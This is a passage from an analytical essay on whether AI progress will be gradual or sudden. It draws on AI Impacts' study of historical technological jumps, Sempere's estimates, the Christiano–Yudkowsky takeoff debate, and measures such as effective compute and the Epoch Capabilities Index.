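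| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, reports that the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge then beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at that rate.

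The size of the telegraph jump depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts chose 140 characters, the original limit for a tweet. The 1858 transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and it failed within about a month. A steamship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so measuring with a letter that long would have shown no progress in 1858.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of more than a century. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress but only 1.4% of the data points. The rest of the progress came from ordinary improvement and from jumps that were too small or too doubtful to qualify.

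These figures changed Grace's mind a little. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than about ten years of progress as rare on measures people naturally care about. In 2020 Grace wrote that jumps, especially large ones, were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 seems to have been a jump of between 10 and 25 years, but the data are poor, and two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like much bigger jumps. American cotton production was growing about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it. The printing press made books much cheaper, but the switch from parchment to paper had apparently caused a similar fall in price not long before. Neither computer chess nor AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began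 the deep learning boom, produced a jump of even ten years.

Penicillin is the most surprising absence. AI Impacts looked at syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses, and found that American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant. AI Impacts did not measure other infections, so penicillin may still have caused a jump in treating those.

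### Thresholds over the Atlantic

Two of the jumps were threshold effects, like the start of Fermi's reactor. In 1903 the Wrights' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. It could fly only a few hundred feet, but if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a jump.

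For the next sixteen years, aeroplanes became faster without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the best liner. The record jumped in a single day because it now included sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed.

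The intercontinental missile had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed at the start. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the speed it needs to travel a distance *d* is at least

v = √(g × d)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this comes to about 5 kilometres per second. The missile climbs at 45 degrees, so its forward speed is about 70% of that, or nearly 7,000 knots. A slow missile simply falls into the sea.

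The Soviet R-7 missile first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, probably at about 10,000 knots. Its exact speed is uncertain, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* shows that it was at least a century ahead of the trend in speed. If it had been less than a century ahead, its forward speed would have been under 2,314 knots, and it would have landed within 300 kilometres of its launch site.

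Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, so anyone who plotted the two together could have predicted the jump in the speed of weapons once rockets had enough range. Nobody could have predicted it from the record of Atlantic crossings alone, which included only ships and aeroplanes.

The atomic bomb is a less certain example. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) argues that the first bomb could not have been feeble, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that weak bombs are possible. The American Davy Crockett, for example, could yield only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still some 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The more basic reason for the jump is that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no other energy source falls in between, so even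 a poor design was likely to beat every earlier explosive by a wide margin.

AI could have thresholds like the aeroplane's. If a job requires a week of unsupervised work, a system that manages three days may be nearly useless for it, even if the previous year's system managed only three hours. Someone tracking only the number of people doing that job would see no sign of this progress until a system passed the threshold.

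### Features, performance and growth rates

AI Impacts also found that jumps were more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to overall performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean. The 16 trends in product features contained 73 of the 88 jumps, an average of 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six measures of overall performance had only two jumps between them, and neither equaled a century of progress at the earlier rate.

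AGI depends on performance across many tasks, so this seems to favour a gradual arrival, with sudden gains in particular abilities along the way. But the pattern is weaker than it looks, because about half of the 73 jumps come from warships and tall structures. Two measures of warship size account for 17, and four measures of the height of buildings and other structures account for at least 20, since a single tall building often broke several records.

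Ships and buildings are also poor evidence about technology. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, points out that many of these records fell because somebody wanted an enormous ship or tower and could pay for it, without any real change in what engineers knew how to do. The pattern may still be real, since people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, but six performance trends are too few to tell.

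Jumps tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps had a sharp change of rate, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without jumps. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The overlap is also partly a result of the method, because when progress speeds up a lot, the first fast point usually lies far above the old line, and AI Impacts records the same event as both a jump and a change of rate.

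Superconductors show both effects. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only when it is very cold. The record temperature rose from 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, at about 0.41 kelvin a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30. In 1987 YBCO reached 93 kelvin:

(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the rate of increase after the discovery of the superconductor YBCO at 5.7 kelvin a year, almost fourteen times the earlier rate. The data run to 2015 and include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record reached about 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there until 2026, when researchers raised it to about 150, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature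 record set at ordinary pressures*. That is an average of about half a kelvin a year since 1993, close to the rate before YBCO.

Other spurts ended too. After the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders put up four taller pyramids in about a century. The last reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything higher for nearly four thousand years. The best explosives had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight in 1945 and 5 million times by 1960, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). No weapon since has done much better.

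A jump is therefore a reason to expect fast progress for a while, but not indefinitely. This matters for AGI because Genewein and colleagues' routes to superintelligence all need progress to continue past the human level. A new method that suddenly produced AGI might keep improving quickly or reach a limit within a few years, since both have happened after past jumps.

### What the figures leave uncertain

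AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes the 32% as a loose upper limit on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. But it examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

The average rate of jumps depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated the yearly rate of large, robust jumps in each trend, then averaged across the trends, and got about one per thousand years. Pooling the years from all the trends instead gives a much lower rate, even when smaller and less certain jumps are counted, because a trend that goes back to the pyramids adds thousands of years in which hardly anyone recorded anything.

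Grace herself judged which jumps were robust, and someone else might draw the line elsewhere. She expected more work to change many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three. That seems reasonable for the bomb and the missile, where the jump is huge however one fits the earlier trend, but it is less reassuring for ships.

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a ship about six times as large as any other afloat. There was no complete record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts compared it with the largest warships of the Royal Navy. This substitute is sensible because the biggest ship in the world three years earlier had been only slightly larger than the biggest warship. If warships grew exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years early by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity.

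But the warships' growth had been speeding up, and a hyperbola fits it well:

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to match the data. The quantity in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts an infinitely large ship. On this curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 years early, but even a much larger ship launched that year would have been at most 11 years early, because the curve predicts ships of every size by 1869.

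AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports both results. The hyperbola was obviously wrong about the 1870s, but in 1858 nobody could have rejected it based only on how well it fitted the warship data. The same difficulty arises with AI. If progress is already accelerating, a forecaster who draws an exponential will see a jump where one who draws a steeper curve sees the trend continuing. A steeper curve that is about to go to infinity can also explain away almost any jump.

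The forecaster Nuño Sempere's separate study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, puts the Great Eastern 41 years ahead of its time, because no passenger ship was longer until 1899. AI Impacts' figure of 400 years is how long shipbuilders would have needed if they had kept improving at the old rate, but they sped up. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse of 1897 at 14,349 gross tons, well below the Great Eastern's 18,915, but larger ships followed within a few years. Brunel gained little from his lead, since the ship lost money for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable.

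Sempere found the same sensitivity in the time it takes to go around the world. The first aeroplane trip to break the record, in 1931, was 11 years early if progress means cutting a fixed number of days each year, and about 40 years early if it means cutting a fixed percentage. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are one year and 27.5 years. The percentage version is better here, because the other one eventually predicts negative travel times.

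### A less selective sample

Sempere later took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, to avoid choosing them for their jumps. In Sempere (2020), *A prior for technological discontinuities*, 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, which gives four out of 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to about 10%.

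The guess of a third has a little support. In a comment on the post, an AI Impacts researcher noted that eight of the technologies were also in the AI Impacts study. Sempere had judged seven of them as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as possibly a medium one. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those eight, all large and robust.

Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are weaker. He mostly read each technology's Wikipedia article and used his judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. But he also thought that by requiring a clear earlier trend, AI Impacts excluded real jumps that were poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after printing. The 10% and the 32% are also based on different counts, because Sempere counted technologies, and a single technology can have dozens of measures, any of which might jump.

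He raised his estimate for AI to about 30%, but admitted that he had no principled way of doing so. History alone gives a lower figure. If about one technology in ten has a large, clear jump at some point, a forecaster should treat a jump in AI as a real possibility but not assume that one will happen.

Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and enough variables almost anything looks continuous. He asked whether the growth of large ships had seemed continuous to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept out most foreigners until American steamships arrived in 1853. This is a fair objection to using smooth graphs as reassurance, but the graphs can still help with prediction. A Japanese official with good records of Western shipbuilding would have been much less surprised.

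Measuring jumps in years of progress creates a further problem for AI, because AI's inputs grow so fast. In the same discussion in 2020, a commenter imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project, about ten thousand times as expensive as the largest projects then known. Given how fast computing for AI was growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity. On Genewein and colleagues' trend for effective compute, a ten-year jump would mean a ten-billion-fold increase at once.

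Economic output grows much more slowly, at about 3% a year worldwide. If AI doubled it in a single year, output would jump about 22 years ahead of trend. This could happen even if computing power had grown exactly on trend.

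## Why progress might be gradual, and why it might leap

World output is also the yardstick that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped to pioneer training on human feedback, chose in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of

2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19% a year

or about six times the present rate. Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", although the world economy has never grown nearly so fast, because the alternative is a leap from ordinary growth to something far beyond it.

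His reasoning is partly commercial. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could probably have spent half as much on an AI that merely transformed the economy, and made enormous profits. Investors are unlikely to have missed that opportunity, so the world should change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive.

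Yudkowsky replied to the essay line by line, then debated it with Christiano in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects economic growth to stay at roughly 5% a year until a superintelligent AI kills everyone. He thinks weaker systems will barely affect output, because regulators and institutions limit how quickly they can be put to use. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. Ordinary growth today therefore fits both views. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how an improvement in one part of a technology affects the whole.

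### When one part improves

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on the assumption that progress will be fairly smooth, with general abilities rising roughly in step with computing power, data and research effort. The plan doesn't assume a steady pace over time, since AI may itself multiply the research effort.

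AI Impacts found that large jumps in progress are rare. One proposed explanation applies when many people are working hard on the same goal. Their work divides into subproblems. Some are complements, so progress on one is soon limited by slow progress on the others. Others are substitutes whose contributions add up, so a lucky year in one tends to offset an unlucky year in another. Researchers also take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer big ones to find.

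A small example shows how much depends on the way the parts combine. Take a system with ten equally important parts, each at level 100, and improve one of them tenfold. If overall performance is the geometric mean of the parts, it rises by a factor of

10^(1/10) ≈ 1.26

or 26%. If the weakest part governs, as in a chain, performance doesn't rise at all, because nine parts are still at 100. If the contributions add up, the average rises from 100 to 190. But if the parts are substitutes and only the best one counts, as when users can choose among rival designs, the whole tenfold jump comes through.

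Now suppose that nine parts are at 100 and the tenth doesn't exist. The geometric mean is zero. Somebody then invents a dreadful version of the missing part, at level 1:

(100⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 63

Performance goes from nothing to 63 because of a part that is a hundred times worse than the others.

| How the parts combine | One of ten parts improves tenfold | A missing part appears at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
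| Geometric mean | 100 to 126 | 0 to 63 |
| Weakest part governs | No change | 0 to 1 |
| Contributions add up (average) | 100 to 190 | 90 to 90.1 |
| Best part governs | 100 to 1,000 | No change |

Shah and colleagues picture intelligence as a mixture of ingredients, some of which make each other more useful and some of which simply add up, so no single advance raises the total very far. Christiano stresses that designers can trade one ingredient for another, for example by using more computing power to make up for a clumsy method. Yudkowsky thinks an essential ingredient may be almost entirely missing until somebody finds it, as does Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

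Today's models are plainly useful, which is a problem for the simplest version of the missing-part view. If intelligence were several parts multiplied together, a model missing one of them would be useless. Byrnes can reply that different tasks need different parts. His example of what language models can't do is start a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

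The averaging argument also weakens when contributions are correlated. Relative to its size, the total of ten independent contributions varies only about a third as much as a single one (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 0.74, and most of the smoothing is gone. Shah and colleagues claim only that progress on different subproblems is partly independent. A general method breaks that independence by improving several areas at once, as the transformer did with translation, image recognition and the prediction of protein shapes.

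### Many small innovations, or a few large ones

Robin Hanson, an economist who has debated Yudkowsky on this subject since 2008, thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he believes most of the value lies in the more specific tools. He expects intelligence to improve as organisms and industries do, through lots of little things, although academics like to reduce a field to a simple essence.

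Hanson has suggested testing whether AI research depends unusually heavily on a few big ideas by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated on a few papers. Most disciplines have almost the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. That distribution is still very unequal. By the usual fit, the top 1% of papers collect about an eighth of all citations, and the top 10% over two-fifths. Hanson also concedes that citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its advance. If so, a field that had just produced something like the atomic bomb could have the same distribution as any other.

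A more direct test by researchers at MIT goes against him. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations of those years from small models to measure what each contributed. Together, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, attributes most of the estimated total gain to a few innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computing, mainly the switch from older networks to the transformer.

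This differs from Genewein and colleagues' account, in which most of the gains came from many small improvements, but it doesn't imply a sudden jump. Suppose a new method doubles its advantage over the old one with each tenfold increase in computing power. It would be twice as efficient after one such increase and 64 times as efficient after six. Even if the idea arrives all at once, companies would get the benefit over several years, as they buy more chips. Christiano could therefore still be right that the gains arrive smoothly, even though Hanson would be wrong about where the value lies.

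In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) lists three estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the computing that language models need, all between six and eight months. He argues that this picture of steady improvement is somewhat misleading. Where it is accurate, he thinks it reflects language models' heavy use of data and computing, which a more brain-like method would not share.

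### If an idea is ready, does someone find it?

Christiano's argument also assumes that valuable ideas don't remain undiscovered for long. The classic evidence comes from the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who in 1922 listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, such as boats and steam engines, an invention like the steamboat is more or less inevitable.

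Later critics objected that the list used such broad labels that two quite different devices could count as the same invention. Simultaneous discoveries can also arise by chance, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated by comparing discoverers to blindfolded people picking apples. If each workable idea attracts one successful discoverer on average, and chance decides who finds what, then 26% of the ideas will have two or more discoverers, 37% will have exactly one, and 37% (1/*e*) will have none. Researchers can therefore make many simultaneous discoveries and still miss over a third of the workable ideas in their field.

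Progress can leap even when several teams make the same discovery at about the same time. In early 1987, groups in the United States and Beijing reported the superconductor YBCO within weeks of each other, and the record temperature for superconductivity rose by as much as it would have in 140 years at the earlier rate. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous discoveries is better evidence that no single team will keep a long lead than that progress will be gradual.

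S. Colum Gilfillan, another American sociologist, went further in 1935. After tracing the history of ships from the floating log to the motor vessel, he argued that a great invention is a long accumulation of small details, with no clear beginning or end. Brunel's Great Eastern fits this description, because shipbuilders had already used iron hulls, paddle wheels, screw propellers and sails. Yet its size was centuries ahead of the old trend. Techniques can build up slowly until someone with enough money uses them to build something on a much larger scale.

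### A missing principle

Yudkowsky mainly objects that Christiano's essay treats smooth progress as the default and leaves others to prove an exception. He argues that a machine with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the performance. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

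Bitcoin is a less helpful example of a leap than it seems. It was new, but it began in January 2009 and took about two years to be worth one dollar. Its effect on the world grew gradually.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, but they can't build even a crude spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, whereas companies want useful AI and so will develop general abilities as early as they can, in crude forms. Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes differ, but says the human case is still evidence. Evolution made small changes to an ape and produced competence in engineering, mathematics and much else that it had never selected for. He argues that some small changes to a mind must therefore bring many abilities at once.

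This is a good argument that such changes are possible, but weaker evidence about individual brains. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not build a spacecraft either, and AI Impacts points out that much of the human advantage may come from language and the sharing of discoveries.

Byrnes makes the most specific prediction. He thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm in about 100 million similar units, and that nobody yet knows what the algorithm is. The instructions for building a brain had to fit in the genome, which holds less than 800 megabytes, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. Once researchers find it, he expects human-level AI to need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training. He expects the step from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of work and at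 most two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress in language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

The genome argument is not enough to support Byrnes's conclusion. A program that trains a small language model also fits in a few hundred lines, and most of the information in the finished model comes from its training data. So a short learning algorithm could differ from the brain's, and it could take a lot of compute to run. Like Aston's atomic masses, the brain shows what is possible but not when we will achieve it.

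Byrnes admits that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years. His examples of late inventions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where players tend to hit the ball. Neither changed much overnight. Bernard Sadow's 1970 suitcase had four small wheels and a strap, and it wobbled. The upright model with a long handle followed in 1987.

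He also used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, to show that fame and a million-dollar prize don't guarantee a quick solution. The example was fair, since mathematicians had gone more than 160 years without a proof when he wrote. But Byrnes expected language models to remain everyday research tools, like search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is strong evidence against that prediction.

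His best reply to Christiano is that anyone who expects a new method to improve gradually should be able to name the obstacle that will slow it down, one that lets it do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence for years. Earlier inventions usually had such an obstacle. Early aeroplanes lacked range, and YBCO is a brittle ceramic that is hard to make into wire. But nobody could have been sure of these obstacles before the inventions existed, so failing to think of one for brain-like AI is only weak evidence that there won't be any.

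Even if AI needs a new paradigm, it may not have to differ much from the current one. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning before answering in 2024. A new paradigm might abandon only the last of these or nearly all of them. If it resembled the transformer, developers could use their existing chips and data and might adopt it within a year or two. The gaps between landmarks also shrink, from 43 years to two, but that may be because recent advances are easier to remember.

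### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr describes progress as a mix of leaps and gradual improvement. In 1990 he distinguished macroinventions, radical new ideas with little precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that make an existing technique better or cheaper. Most gains in productivity come from microinventions. But improvements to any one technique eventually run out, and a macroinvention gives people something new to improve. Mokyr defines macroinventions by the novelty of the idea rather than its economic effect, so the hot-air balloon of 1783 qualifies even though it did little for the economy.

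On this view, a macroinvention need not cause a jump when it appears. Newcomen's engine wasted most of its fuel, and the Wrights' first aeroplane was no use for travel. The jump may come years later, after many microinventions, or it may not come at all.

AI Impacts' ten largest clear jumps mostly fit this. Four were bigger versions of things people already built: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge. Djoser's builders had also switched from mud brick to stone. Another four came when a working technology could finally span the Atlantic: the two telegraph cables, Alcock and Brown's flight, and the intercontinental missile. Only the atomic bomb and the superconductor YBCO depended directly on a newly discovered effect or material.

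The list fits poorly with the claim that competition prevents large jumps by capturing the gains earlier. Armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries. The *Daily Mail* had been offering £10,000 for a non-stop Atlantic flight since 1913, and several teams were racing for the prize when Alcock and Brown won it. Progress still jumped in both cases. A gap in knowledge held back explosives, the need for a minimum range held back the Atlantic flight, and competitors could not collect part of the reward by getting halfway.

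AI Impacts' records also give Byrnes only limited support. YBCO is the closest match to his scenario. No theory had pointed to it, its discoverers didn't need a huge budget, and the recipe was so simple that school students were soon making it. But it improved only one property of one kind of material. None of the ten events gave people competence in many fields at once, as he expects of brain-like AI. This is only weak evidence against him, because AI Impacts examined few algorithms and nothing much like a mind.

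The jumps are therefore better evidence for thresholds than for hidden principles. Shah and colleagues also find thresholds the most convincing reason to expect a jump in AI. For example, a model might gain many abilities at once when its reasoning becomes coherent enough. They still think this is unlikely to matter much, since other technologies have thresholds too and large jumps remain rare. Their confidence rests partly on the assumption that no sufficiently large paradigm shift is coming, because one would force them to rethink their whole approach.

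### Gradual to the makers, sudden to everyone else

By October 1905 the Wrights had been improving their aeroplanes steadily for years. They then stopped flying for two and a half years while they looked for buyers, and many people in Europe took them for frauds. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur made a flight of less than two minutes, ordinary for him, at a racecourse near Le Mans, and French opinion reversed within days.

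The makers of an invention can measure progress long before it matters to other people, who notice only once the result becomes useful or public. The delay is longer when the work is secret or when the invention must reach some threshold before it is useful.

Fermi's reactor had both. Suppose that each neutron in a pile leads to *k* new ones on average. As long as *k* is below 1, a single starting neutron produces a total of

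1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons before the reaction dies out. That is 10 neutrons if *k* is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99, and 1,000 if it is 0.999. On a graph, the count seems to explode. But Fermi's team in effect plotted the inverse of the count, which fell steadily towards zero as they added layers of graphite and uranium. From this they predicted that the pile would sustain a reaction at about the 56th layer, and they stopped at the 57th.

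Yudkowsky uses the same physics to argue that AI could suddenly take off once it can improve itself. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons has almost vanished if *k* is 0.999, but has grown about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. The comparison is sound but limited, since the first reactor produced only half a watt that day and large reactors took almost two more years to build. The team also knew roughly when they would reach the threshold, because they knew from theory what to plot. AI researchers don't have a number that must reach 1 for a system to become generally intelligent.

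Outsiders get more warning when unfinished versions are worth selling. In 2021 Christiano predicted a series of bad coding assistants, each slightly less bad than the one before, and roughly that has happened in public. Byrnes expects no such series for his new method. He thinks it would struggle to attract money or attention until it could do things that language models can't, and by then it would be close to superintelligence. Its developers might never release an early version.

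How large a jump looks also depends on how good existing technology is. AI Impacts compares new software to a better audio player, which can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost but causes no great upheaval, because everyone already has a player that is nearly as good. Similarly, a new kind of AI would make less difference in a world with excellent language models than it would have in 2018. Byrnes does not find this reassuring, because he expects the new method to overtake language models by a very wide margin within a few years at most.

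## AI's own record: smooth inputs and sudden results

In 1996 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four points to two. A year later it won by 3½ to 2½. To most people this looked like a sudden reversal, but chess programs had been improving steadily for decades. AI Impacts followed the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of even ten years. (Deep Blue was not on the list, which covers programs for ordinary computers.)

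The way chess ratings work explains how both can be true. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should take this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program rated 100 points below the champion should score 36% in their games, and one rated 100 points above should score 64%. If programs gain 50 points a year, they go from the lower rating to the higher one in four years. The ratings rise steadily throughout, but the champion goes from winning most matches to losing most of them.

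AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was closer to a jump. Programs had to label photographs, and an answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%. By AI Impacts' method, it was

(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

early. Two contests are hardly a trend, so the figure is rough, but it is well short of ten years. Yet the runner-up in 2012 still had an error rate of 26.2%, and within two years nearly every serious entrant had switched to networks like AlexNet. A jump too small for AI Impacts to count redirected a whole field.

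Algorithms in older fields also improved mostly in small steps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. She warned that these fields had probably improved faster than average, because people tend to measure what is improving.

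### Multiplying the inputs

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The estimate combines yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold), which multiply to just over 11. The first two factors alone multiply to 3.75, which is consistent with the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs.

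The third factor is much less certain. Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which works out at only about 1.7-fold a year. One of the newer estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite is sixfold. Small differences in a yearly rate soon become large ones:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute in one year | In three years |
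|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 6.4-fold | 260-fold |
| 3-fold | 11-fold | 1,400-fold |
| 6-fold | 22.5-fold | 11,000-fold |

Growth in hardware has also slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. That figure already combines better chips with higher spending. If total capacity comes to grow at the same rate and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute will grow 7.5-fold a year rather than 11-fold. This is still extremely fast. The growth rate has changed, but nothing in these inputs looks like a sudden jump.

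### Where the algorithmic gains came from

Genewein and colleagues credit many small changes for the steady growth in efficiency, while Gundlach and colleagues trace most of it to two innovations.

The larger was the transformer, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes and compared how much computing each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the curves continue to the budgets of 2023, the gap becomes 352-fold. The other innovation corrected a recipe. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, until DeepMind's Chinchilla study in 2022 showed that the two should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues value this at 3.7-fold, and everything else they count at 2.6-fold. Since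 the factors multiply, logarithms are the fair way to divide the credit:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

where 3,360 is the total gain they can account for.

This is a long extrapolation, because the study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The study's total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. The difference could come from better data or from many small changes that the study did not test. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which by another estimate are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

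If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, algorithmic progress looks smooth partly because training budgets grew smoothly, and its measured rate depends on which model is the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with a plain transformer, because its advantage there stays at a factor of two.

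So the three factors in the multiplication are not independent, and if spending on chips stalled, algorithmic progress would probably slow as well. This dependence on computing power also limits what a sudden discovery could do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, even if automated researchers produced a leap in algorithms, AI would not become vastly more capable until companies had built the data centres. However, an idea that needs a lot of computing power can look mediocre in small trials, so a laboratory could have the next transformer for some time without knowing it.

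### The Epoch Capabilities Index

It is harder to measure what all this effort produces, because models soon outgrow any single test. The Epoch AI solution is to link many tests together in the Epoch Capabilities Index. On each test, a model's expected result follows an S-shaped curve:

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *k* is how sharply results improve around that difficulty. Models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so Epoch can estimate all these numbers together. The index is similar to a chess rating, with tests in place of opponents. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. The index is only as good as the tests, and some developers optimise their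 models for them.

Epoch AI finds that the record has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. It rose 6 points a year among earlier models, which did not reason at length before answering. The change came with OpenAI's first reasoning models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 143, while the older trend had reached only 134 and would have taken about 16 more months to reach o1's score. AI Impacts found that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress, and this looks like a small example.

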